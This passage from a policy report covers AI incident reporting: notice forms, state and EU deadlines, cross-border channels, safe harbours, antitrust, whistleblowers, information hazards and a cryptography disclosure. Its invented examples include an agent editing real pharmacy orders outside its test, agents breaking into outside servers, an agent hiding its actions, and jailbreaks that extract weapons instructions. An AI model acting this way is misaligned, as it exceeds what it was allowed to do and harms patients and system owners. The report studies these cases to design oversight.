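The EU already uses this approach for cybersecurity. Under its NIS2 directive, important organisations give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. Under the AI code of practice, a company follows its initial report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis, which covers any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses.

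The American state laws do this only in part. Under all three, a company that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so it could lawfully send a few lines and never explain the cause.

The fields below are one way to divide the work. They borrow from the state forms and the EU code, and add items that neither the Medicare email nor the state forms covered well.

| First notice, within 24 hours of detection | Updates, when an important fact changes and at least every four weeks | Cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident |
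|---|---|---|
| A contact who answers at any hour, and a reference number | The same reference number | A full timeline, with the date on which each clock started and stopped |
| When the event happened and when the company found it | Corrections to earlier entries, marked as corrections | What the model's task was and what it did instead |
| What was affected, and whether it is still going on | New victims, new harm, and who else has received a notice | Why the safeguards failed, and why detection took as long as it did |
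| What the recipient should do now | Whether that advice has changed | What the company has changed, and how it tested the change |
| The model, and whether this was a test, internal use or a released product | Whether other models or customers are at risk | Similar events and near misses |
| What the company is sure of and what it doesn't know | Which open questions it has answered | Which questions it could not answer |

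The state forms have no field for the date of detection, so an official in New York might be unable to tell from a report whether the company met the 72-hour limit, even though the form exists partly to enforce it. Recording detection dates would also let officials see, over several years, which companies notice their own incidents quickly.

Unlike the state forms, the draft leaves the legal category out of the first notice. A company may need lawyers and several days to decide whether an event qualifies. The recipient wants to know which server to switch off, and can act on that whatever the lawyers conclude. The company could send the legal reasons separately by the statutory deadline.

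Some companies will worry that an honest mistake in an early report could count as a false statement. California and Illinois prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies could rely on that exemption more easily if they marked each fact as certain, likely or unknown.

Here is a first notice for an invented incident. A developer was testing an agent on a practice copy of an online pharmacy's order system, and the agent edited real orders instead.

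| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sent | Tuesday 6 April 2027, 11.00, Pacific time |
| To | The pharmacy's duty manager, by telephone and then in writing. Copy to the national cyber agency, without customers' names |
| Contact | Duty engineer, on a number staffed day and night. Reference 0406-1 |
| When it happened | Monday 5 April, between about 1.00 and 3.00 |
| When we found it | Tuesday 6 April, 9.00. We have found no earlier alert so far |
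| What happened | An AI agent changed the dosage instructions on 52 customer orders |
| Still going on? | No. We stopped the agent at 9.10 |
| What to do now | Hold any of these orders that have not left. Telephone the other customers. We attach the old and new instructions for each order |
| Model and setting | Unreleased model, internal test |
| Certain | The 52 orders on the list |
| Not yet known | Whether the agent changed other orders, whether anyone took a wrong dose, and why the agent used the real system |
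| Next update | Today at 17.00, or at once if we learn that someone is hurt |

An engineer could write this in about twenty minutes. The pharmacist can act on it immediately, even though the company can't yet explain what went wrong. The copy for the cyber agency leaves out the names because the agency can look for other victims without knowing who takes which medicine.

### One incident, several governments

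On Thursday 8 April at 14.00, the pharmacy calls back. A customer in Ireland is seriously ill in hospital after taking a double dose, and staff still can't reach four other customers. Assume that the company has signed the EU code, that all three state laws apply to it, and that a court would call this a "loss of control". The company now has these deadlines.

| Recipient | Deadline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
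| An appropriate emergency authority, under all three state laws | Friday 9 April, 14.00 | 24 hours, because four people may still be in danger |
| New York's reporting office | Sunday 11 April, 14.00 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | Sunday 11 April, 14.00 | 72 hours |
| The EU AI Office | 21 or 23 April | 15 days, counted from finding the agent's role or from learning of the injury |
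| California's Office of Emergency Services | 23 April | 15 days |

The state deadlines started only after someone had gone to hospital, so none were running on Tuesday, when a warning could have done the most good.

A company can manage the different dates by working to the earliest one. The definitions cause more trouble. For the American states, the company's lawyers have to decide whether an agent that edited the wrong website was out of control, and the statutes don't define "loss of control". In Europe it is enough that the model led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to someone's health. A lawyer in Chicago might conclude that the developer never lost control, because an engineer stopped the agent as soon as anyone looked, while a colleague in Brussels reports that the agent acted outside its task. Even if both were writing honestly, an official who compared the two documents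 might suspect that one of them was misleading.

If the company finds a fifty-third order the following week, it has to correct every report, and any government it forgets to notify will keep planning around the old number.

The company also can't count on governments to pass the reports along. California's law lists who may receive a report from the state: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Illinois list is similar, and neither includes foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could be read to include the Irish government. As the statutes are written, California could hold a detailed report about an Irish patient without clear authority to send it to Ireland.

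### Common forms and recognition

The simplest remedy is a common core of fields, parts of which already exist. The three states use the same four fields. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing them. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models (MLex, 2025).

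The OECD framework may not do much to unify reports on frontier AI. The European Commission wants its approach to incident reporting to align with the framework, but it said so when it issued draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that this guidance does not address the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models. The framework is also meant to help policymakers understand and compare incidents, which is useful once the facts are known. In an emergency, a night-shift engineer should be able to call a pharmacy without first working through the framework's 29 criteria.

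A common incident report could have a short core section for facts that don't depend on any law, such as times, systems, harm and contact details. Each government could add an annex with its own legal questions. The company would correct the core section once and send the same correction to every recipient. This would keep descriptions of the event consistent, but it would not settle whether the incident is reportable in a given country.

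Mutual recognition would go further, because one government would accept a report made under another's rules. The state laws contain a limited version. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, the state can designate it, and a company can then declare that it will comply with the federal standard instead. After that, violating the federal standard also violates the state law, so a state could in effect make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opt in.

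The terms differ in ways that could undo much of the benefit. New York would still require copies of the federal reports at the same time as they go to federal authorities. Illinois would designate only a federal standard that also requires independent audits, so a scheme that satisfied California and New York might not qualify in Illinois. There is also little to designate yet, because the White House has not launched its reporting system and the October 2026 guidance from the three federal agencies covers control incidents, which the states define differently or not at all. None of the three laws treats a report to another state as sufficient.

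*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the 72-hour limit helps make New York's law another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. This complaint seems overstated for incident reports, because a company that reports to all three states within 72 hours will meet every ordinary deadline. The rules differ more between the United States and the rest of the world than among these states.

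### Channels between countries

International arrangements are mostly still proposals. In October 2026 Singapore proposed a voluntary pilot, which could start without a treaty and let a handful of countries quickly find out whether their officials can read one another's reports. Singapore has an obvious interest because it uses a great deal of American and Chinese AI and would otherwise hear about failures abroad late or not at all. The drawback, as with most voluntary schemes, is that a company with an embarrassing incident can stay out. The pilot would be most informative if the participating governments also sent test notices and timed how long each took to get from a developer in one country to an affected organisation in another.

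Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, has a fuller plan. It calls on governments to agree on compatible categories and common fields for incidents, name national points of contact, set up secure channels for notification and response, and hold cross-border exercises. Microsoft would build the channels on cooperation mechanisms that governments already have. The company accepts mandatory reporting for defined critical incidents and wants protected sharing for near misses and warning signals. The Forum, of which Microsoft is a member, takes a similar position. Common fields would save work for regulators and for Microsoft itself, which sells AI products in many countries. The plan also addresses a failure that has already occurred. If Australia had had a national point of contact, OpenAI could have used it instead of an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

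Appointing contact points should probably come first, because governments can do it in weeks, while agreeing on categories could take years. A duty officer in Dublin could act on the pharmacy notice above without agreed categories.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the US had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly described what would go through the channel, who would respond, or how quickly, so it is hard to tell whether it works yet.

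A first notice would also be hardest to send to a rival government. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry's server, a useful warning would have to identify the server's exact weakness and disclose that an American agent had been inside. Officials in Washington might want to delay the warning or remove the details. But if Chinese security staff found the agent first, they would have to guess whether it was a test gone wrong or an attack, and they might conclude it was an attack.

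## Protecting those who share without shielding them from scrutiny

A company can know whom to warn and still decide to say nothing. Its lawyers will first ask who could use the warning against the company, and that risk may deter it from sending the warning even when doing so would clearly help everyone else.

### Why a firm stays silent

Suppose an AI agent that a company was testing nearly broke into an outside firm's server because its instructions left out an important rule. Other developers probably use similar instructions, and an engineer could warn them in an afternoon. But a regulator might read the warning as an admission and impose a penalty. If another of the company's agents later did break into a server, the victim's lawyers could ask a court for the message and use it to show that the company knew about the problem. Competitors would learn a little about how the company tests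 its agents, and might be uneasy about receiving the message, since regular private exchanges between rivals can look like collusion.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that taking part in a voluntary channel might trigger a legal duty to report. New York's 72-hour reporting period, for example, can start before a developer is certain that an incident has occurred. If an engineer tells other firms "we think the agent hid its actions from us", the company has created a dated record of what it believed. The Forum expects companies to share less under such conditions, and they probably would.

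The Forum's proposal that sharing should not trigger reporting obligations could mean two things. The first is that joining a channel creates no new duties, which is reasonable. The second is that a company need not report facts it has already shared, which could let it avoid a report by telling its competitors first. The Forum asks only for careful scoping. A law could resolve the ambiguity by stating that sharing neither creates nor removes a duty to report.

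The invented figures below illustrate how these risks add up for the company whose agent nearly broke into the server. Five other developers each have a 10% chance of making the same mistake next year, which would cost each developer that made it $4 million. A warning would halve that chance, saving the five an expected $1 million in total. The company gains $200,000 by sharing, mostly because the others will share their own warnings in return.

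| Effect on the company of sharing | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings it gets in return | +$200,000 | +$200,000 |
| Staff time | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Added risk of losing a $20 million lawsuit | −$400,000 (2%) | −$50,000 (0.25%) |
| Added risk of a $1 million penalty | −$100,000 (10%) | −$10,000 (1%) |
| Lost advantage over competitors | −$100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Added risk of a $20 million antitrust case | −$100,000 (0.5%) | −$10,000 (0.05%) |
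| Risk of triggering a formal report that costs $250,000 | −$50,000 (20%) | $0 |
| Total | −$600,000 | +$30,000 |

Without protection, the company stays silent, even though the others would gain more from its sharing than it would lose. With protection, sharing leaves the company slightly better off, but a cautious lawyer who put the remaining risk of a lawsuit at 0.5% would reverse that result. The table also assumes that silence has no downside, when a company that hides a problem may look much worse once the problem comes out. Lawmakers can therefore encourage sharing by increasing the consequences of staying silent, as well as by protecting companies that speak up.

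### What each protection covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the obvious American model because it combines most of the protections people now propose for AI. Congress passed it to let companies voluntarily share technical details of cyberattacks with each other and with the government.

Confidentiality is the simplest protection. Recipients promise not to pass the information on, usually in a contract like the one between the Forum's members. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a court can still order them to hand over the information. Under the 2015 Act, a company does not give up trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing information with the federal government.

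Limits on use control what recipients may do with information they legitimately hold. The Forum's list of permitted uses sets these limits for companies, and the 2015 Act sets them for governments. Federal agencies may use what they receive for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing a death or prosecuting certain crimes. Regulators may not use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. This restriction on regulators is hard to enforce because an official who has read a frank report knows what to look for and can request the same facts under other powers.

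An exemption from public records law prevents journalists, competitors and attackers from requesting a report from the agency that holds it. The 2015 Act exempts shared information from the federal Freedom of Information Act, and California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's equivalent. Without an exemption, a company might reasonably leave out the details of an unfixed vulnerability. But the exemption also prevents the public from checking whether the agency acted on the report. California's anonymised yearly summaries will only partly make up for that.

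Limits on use as evidence keep a document out of lawsuits. American hospitals have had this kind of protection since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can analyse a medical error and send the analysis to a safety organisation, and the patient's lawyers generally can't obtain it. The lawyers can still get the medical records and question the nurses. An AI law could similarly protect a company's analysis of an incident but not the AI agent's logs. Companies would then be tempted to put damaging information only in the analysis, so the law would also have to require them to keep the logs.

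A safe harbour limits the legal consequences themselves. The 2015 Act bars lawsuits over the sharing if the company follows the Act's procedures, which include removing personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. InternetUA's *У США готують нові стандарти кіберзахисту через ризики автономних ШІ-атак* (2026) explains that the Act also protects companies that monitor their own systems for threats, since such monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The Act does not bar lawsuits over the breach itself, so customers can still sue a bank that carelessly lost their data and then shared the attackers' methods.

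That distinction is easy to miss in the AI debate. Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which is similar to the protection in the 2015 Act. Protecting companies from liability for any conduct they report would go much further.

### How well the 2015 Act fits AI

The Act covers information about threats to computer systems and the data on them, but some frontier AI risks are not threats of that kind. The answers below follow from the Act's definitions, though no court appears to have tested most of these answers.

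| Information | Does the 2015 Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A software flaw that an AI model has found | Yes |
| The methods of a group trying to steal model weights | Yes |
| An agent's break-in at an outside company | Probably, for the technical details of the break-in. It is less clear for the reasons the agent did it |
| A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions | Unclear, because the safeguard it defeats does not protect a computer system or its data |
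| Large-scale distillation of a competitor's model | Unclear. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service |
| A test result showing that a model helps with a biological weapon | Probably not |
| An agent that submits real forms by mistake | Probably not |

The first row matters more now that AI models find software flaws very quickly. The White House has created a clearinghouse for such flaws called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury helps run, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act offers little for biological risk.

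The Act may not be in force for much longer either. It has lapsed a handful of times in the past two years, and Congress has kept reviving it for short periods. In September 2026 a temporary funding bill moved its expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, three days before the protections were due to expire, the House introduced another temporary bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

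Hardly anyone seems to object to the protections themselves. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal lasting several years. Business groups want a ten-year renewal, which they hope to get through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate next year.

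If the Act lapses, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but not information they share afterwards. A company deciding whether to build a channel, train staff and sign agreements would want assurance that the legal basis will last longer than three months.

### Antitrust

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging jailbreaks is unlikely to do that, because it affects neither prices nor the number of products on sale. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave a similar assurance about sharing cyber threat information in 2014, and the 2015 Act turned it into a legal exemption. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or sharing customer lists, prices or "future competitive planning".

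A safety warning can reveal an AI company's competitive plans. If a developer tells its rivals that a model did alarmingly well on a biological test, they may guess that the developer will delay the model's release. If the rivals then agree to delay their own models too, customers could complain that the companies had restricted supply.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber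 of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance takes less effort than an exemption passed by Congress and is easier to withdraw if companies abuse it. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan and tell the companies whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, such as those who sued in September. An exemption would bind them, but it would also stop them from challenging a real cartel presented as a safety agreement.

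The right form of protection probably depends on what the companies want to do. Guidance should be enough for exchanging jailbreaks and attack methods, where the legal risk is already low. Jointly delaying models is much riskier, and companies would want a statute before agreeing to it. The statute could require them to publish the agreement and let an agency supervise it. The September lawsuit concerns slowing down, so it has little bearing on whether the Forum's channel is lawful. The Forum says it built its channel to comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how in its brief.

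### What Washington has offered

The Super Intelligence Force threatened developers in October but was more conciliatory at a meeting on 12 November. According to an unnamed official cited in 金融界, it argued that the usual standards for regulatory action after a cyber incident might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information. The task force wanted agencies to cap regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer.

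Accounts of the meeting differ on whom the cap would protect. 金融界 describes relief for AI developers. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. These companies would get at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. According to InternetUA, Reuters described protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, also described a discussion about getting critical sectors to report attacks.

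If an AI agent breaks into a bank, the bank is the victim and the developer is responsible for the agent. Leniency is fairly easy to justify for a bank that reports quickly, but for the developer it means forgiving the company that could have prevented the break-in. Most of the accounts suggest the task force was mainly thinking of victims. According to InternetUA, at the same meeting Emil Michael described progress on national standards that would require AI developers to report security incidents.

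A White House memo followed on 7 December, telling agencies to review their policies immediately and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the memo covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that agencies should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report.

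The memo is a start, but a president can only tell federal agencies to hold back. It can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing, and the lawsuit was the largest cost in the worked example above. The memo is also about cybersecurity, so a developer whose agent sends a false tip to the police, without attacking a computer system, might get no protection for coming forward.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much such protection would change AI companies' behaviour. The percentages in the worked example are guesses, and a company's lawyers would also have to guess.

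### How companies can hide what they know

All these protections assume that companies want to be candid and that the law stops them. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall instead assume that developers largely control how anyone produces and shares information about the risks of their models, and may have reasons to prevent, conceal or distort it. The paper draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe four kinds of harmful practice. The table pairs each with a well-documented case from those industries and an invented AI equivalent.

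| Practice | Case from another industry | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing what research happens | From 1954, US cigarette makers jointly funded research that often looked for other causes of cancer | Not test for a danger it expects to find |
| Controlling who sees the results | Drug companies left 23 of 74 registered antidepressant trials unpublished; US regulators considered 22 of them negative or questionable | Publish only the reassuring evaluations |
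| Shaping how far people trust the evidence | A tobacco company's 1969 memo included the line "Doubt is our product" | Call every worrying test unrealistic |
| Avoiding acknowledgement of a risk | In 1994 seven tobacco executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive | Describe a break-in by its agent as routine web traffic |

A safe harbour could help with the second practice, where a company already has a result and is deciding whether to share it. It does very little about the first, because a company can't report the result of a test it never ran. It also can't remove the commercial motive for hiding results. Cigarette makers feared lawsuits, but they would have wanted to hide the link with cancer even if nobody could sue them, because smokers who believed in it might quit.

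Legal protection can even make concealment easier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, points out that litigation eventually brought the information to light in the tobacco case. If the cigarette makers had been able to keep their internal studies out of court by sending them to a protected channel, people might have waited much longer for the truth. The report suggests that companies can instead reduce their legal risk by publishing information about their safety practices and letting others verify it.

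A duty to report does not solve the problem alone either. The chemical company DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, could pass from pregnant workers to their babies. US law already required companies to report substantial health risks to the Environmental Protection Agency. DuPont did not do so, and in 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size, to settle a case over this and other failures to report.

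Ezell and Bucknall offer seven kinds of policy response. One would limit confidentiality protections, but another would expand legal privileges, letting companies keep some communications out of court. Other options would have outsiders assess the risks or require companies to carry out particular experiments. The last two address tests that a company would prefer not to run, which no safe harbour can do.

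The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, takes a firmer line in comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other obligations. For example, suppose a flaw would cost $2 million to fix, and leaving it unfixed creates a 30% chance of a $20 million claim from people it injures. The expected claim is $6 million, so the company fixes the flaw. If a $50,000 report would cancel the claim, the company saves almost $2 million by not fixing the flaw and reporting the injuries afterwards. Nobody should offer that kind of protection, even if it would bring in many reports.

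### Conditions that would prevent abuse

A protection is much harder to abuse if it covers the message but not the event it reports. Regulators could not use a company's voluntary warning as an admission, but they could still demand the logs, interview the engineers and penalise the company for what they found. Injured people could still sue. GovAI's recommendation that governments specify which data developers must preserve matters here, because regulators cannot examine records that the company has deleted.

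Reckless companies should lose the protection. A company is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and goes ahead without a good reason, for example by repeating a test after its own engineers warned that the agent could reach the internet. This exception could discourage companies from receiving warnings from other developers, because a warning is evidence that the recipient knew about the risk. The 2015 Act addresses this problem by providing that receiving a cyber threat indicator creates no duty to act on it. That seems too generous for frontier AI. A company that hears about a dangerous flaw should at least have to check whether its own model has it.

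A safe harbour for companies that report incidents would work better if its protection shrank gradually instead of ending at a fixed deadline. If a law protected only companies that gave notice within 72 hours of detection, OpenAI's protection in the Medicare case would have ended at least 26 days before it wrote to Services Australia. During those 26 days, the safe harbour would have given OpenAI no reason to write. A law could instead give a company full protection for three days and a reduced penalty for the next month, with a much larger penalty if somebody else discovered the incident first.

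These conditions also make the protection less certain, which weakens the incentive to share. A company's lawyers can't be sure in advance that a court will agree the company acted carefully. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty for near misses, where nobody has been hurt, by protecting reports of them almost automatically. Serious incidents deserve more scrutiny, and companies should have to report them even if they get nothing in return.

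### Employees who report

Someone has to be able to tell the authorities when a company does not meet the conditions. Employees can often find out when their company first noticed an incident or whether its managers ignored a warning, which outsiders seldom can.

People with information about AI risks may be afraid to share it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

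SB 53 now bars frontier developers in California from retaliating against some employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. This protection is useful because it applies even when the danger involves no breach of the law. California's general whistleblower law protects all kinds of employees, but mainly when they report something illegal. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

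SB 53's protection has a large gap, however, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes a salesperson who sees a troubling email, and a contractor at an outside evaluation firm, who may be the first to see an agent misbehave. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, also covers contractors and suppliers' staff.

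Information channels could create a new obstacle for whistleblowers. An engineer who receives a confidential warning through a channel and sees a manager ignore it may believe that the sharing agreement forbids telling anyone outside. Companies that sign these agreements should state in them that confidentiality never prevents an employee from going to a regulator. They should also tell this directly to the engineers who use the channel, because most of them will never read the agreement.

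## Sharing information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands

Legal protection may make a company willing to share what it knows, but some of that information would also help an attacker. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that extracts weapons instructions from several companies' models. A rival's engineers need the exact wording to test and fix their own model, but anyone else who gets it can immediately use it to extract the instructions.

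The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper. He distinguished hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from hazardous ideas, which can help an attacker even without the details. Merely drawing attention to something can also be hazardous. If a company announces only that a certain safeguard can fail, attackers learn which safeguard to study.

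How long the information stays dangerous depends on how quickly defenders can act on it. A developer can often fix a jailbreak within weeks, which makes the prompt much less useful. Replacing a weak encryption method can take years because many devices and programs rely on it. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may never become safe to publish, since there may be no fix.

### Ways to limit the spread

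If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of a leak would be 5% with five recipients and 63% with a hundred. A sender can reduce this risk by giving full details to the few recipients who can fix the problem and less to everyone else. Developers sometimes limit access to their models in a similar way. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

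Cybersecurity teams mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how widely a recipient may share a message. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. The table shows how a developer might label different facts about one jailbreak.

| Label | Who may see it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The working prompt and the model's dangerous answer |
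| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The technique behind the prompt |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Signs of the attack that a business could look for in its logs |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | The general type of weakness |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The fact that the developer has fixed the flaw |

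A recipient who wants to share a message more widely has to ask the sender. The labels are quick to apply and security staff already know them, but they depend on trust. They have no legal force of their own, don't override public records laws, and set no rules for how the recipient stores the information.

Senders can also write a redacted version alongside the full one. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, most staff would get a summary of each report on a model's capabilities, without the highly sensitive parts, and a smaller group would get a nearly complete version. Redaction can fail if two companies remove different details from reports on the same flaw, because a reader with both reports may reconstruct the whole.

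Delayed publication works well when a fix is being developed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and everyone else knows roughly when they will find out.

Whoever receives the full version has to store it securely. An office that collected details of unfixed flaws and dangerous test results from every developer would be an obvious target for spies. It could keep the most dangerous material on computers with no internet connection and record who opens each file. For some results, it would be safer still for officials to read the file on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions.

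### Sorting early signs into zones

Tiers are easier to use if companies and officials agree in advance which results go to whom. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, proposed a system for this in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). It starts from a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would identify the simpler abilities that a model is likely to acquire before reaching that line, called precursory capabilities, and sort them into zones by how close they are to it.

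A developer would report a precursory capability to government AI safety institutes as soon as its internal tests revealed one, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the reports more strictly as a capability approached the red line, and classify them if necessary. They would also share the information with their counterparts in other countries, provided those counterparts could keep it secure.

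This is a sensible approach, because sharing an early sign is usually less dangerous than sharing details of a finished capability, and it leaves more time to respond. It would also have been a change, since Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary frameworks they reviewed required companies to share such information before release. OpenAI, for example, published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model.

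The hardest part, agreeing on the precursory capabilities and the zones, is not yet done. Pistillo and Stix leave it to the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and those companies have an interest in zones that begin late. A model that improves quickly could also pass through a whole zone between two tests.

Belfield would have companies start sharing before training begins. Belfield lists eight things a company could disclose:

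- when training will start and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what the training data contains, including any biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- what protects the data and the model from theft and sabotage
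- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Belfield would share the riskiest details only with governments, but some of them are hard to hide. The largest computing clusters, according to Belfield, are increasingly easy to identify, partly because satellites can see their power supplies. Commercial secrets are a harder problem. For most of the items, Belfield says only that companies and governments must weigh the downsides of disclosure against the public benefit, so a company that prefers secrecy would have plenty of room to argue against disclosure.

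### One test result in four versions

A hypothetical example shows how the two proposals could work together. Before training a model, a company tells its government that the data includes biological sequences. It also forecasts the result of a biosecurity test in which 50 non-specialists will use the finished model to plan harmless laboratory tasks that experts have chosen as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The company expects 16 people to succeed, up from 12 of 50 with its previous model. It has agreed with officials on an outer warning zone that starts at 15 successes, an inner zone that starts at 25, and a red line at 35.

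Halfway through training, 19 of 50 people succeed. That is far below the red line but already above the forecast for the finished model. Without the forecast, officials would not know the result was a surprise. But it might be luck. If the new model were no more helpful than the old one, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in eight. The company should report the result now, say how uncertain it is, and repeat the test with more people.

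| Recipient | What it gets | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The home government's AI institute and biosecurity specialists | Everything, including the tasks and the model's answers, under TLP:RED or stricter government rules | Repeat the test, judge the threat and start preparing defences |
| AI institutes in allied countries | The score, the zone and the general kind of task, from the home institute | Test models from their own developers |
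| Other frontier developers | The general kind of ability that improved, under TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Run a similar test on their own models |
| The public | A statement that the model has entered an early warning zone, and what the company is doing about it | Compare the company's actions with its promises |

The last row comes from Belfield's approach, since Pistillo and Stix set public disclosure aside. The statement carries its own risk, because spies and criminals would learn from it which model is worth stealing. The company could reasonably delay the statement for a few weeks while it tightened its security.

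If a later test put the model in the inner zone, the home government might classify the tasks and answers, and far fewer people at the company would see them. Allied institutes might then get only a request to run a particular test.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to make similar choices about a real discovery in late 2026. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies first told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", then published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

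Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described improved attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them put few people at risk.

By 5 December much of the news had already come out, in a confusing order:

- On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, the newer kind that experts designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.
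- On 2 December, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries about encryption now in use. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office on the same day, the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).
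- On 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research. It had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported.

At least one other company, the internet services firm Cloudflare, knew something. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" in a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

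| Who | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
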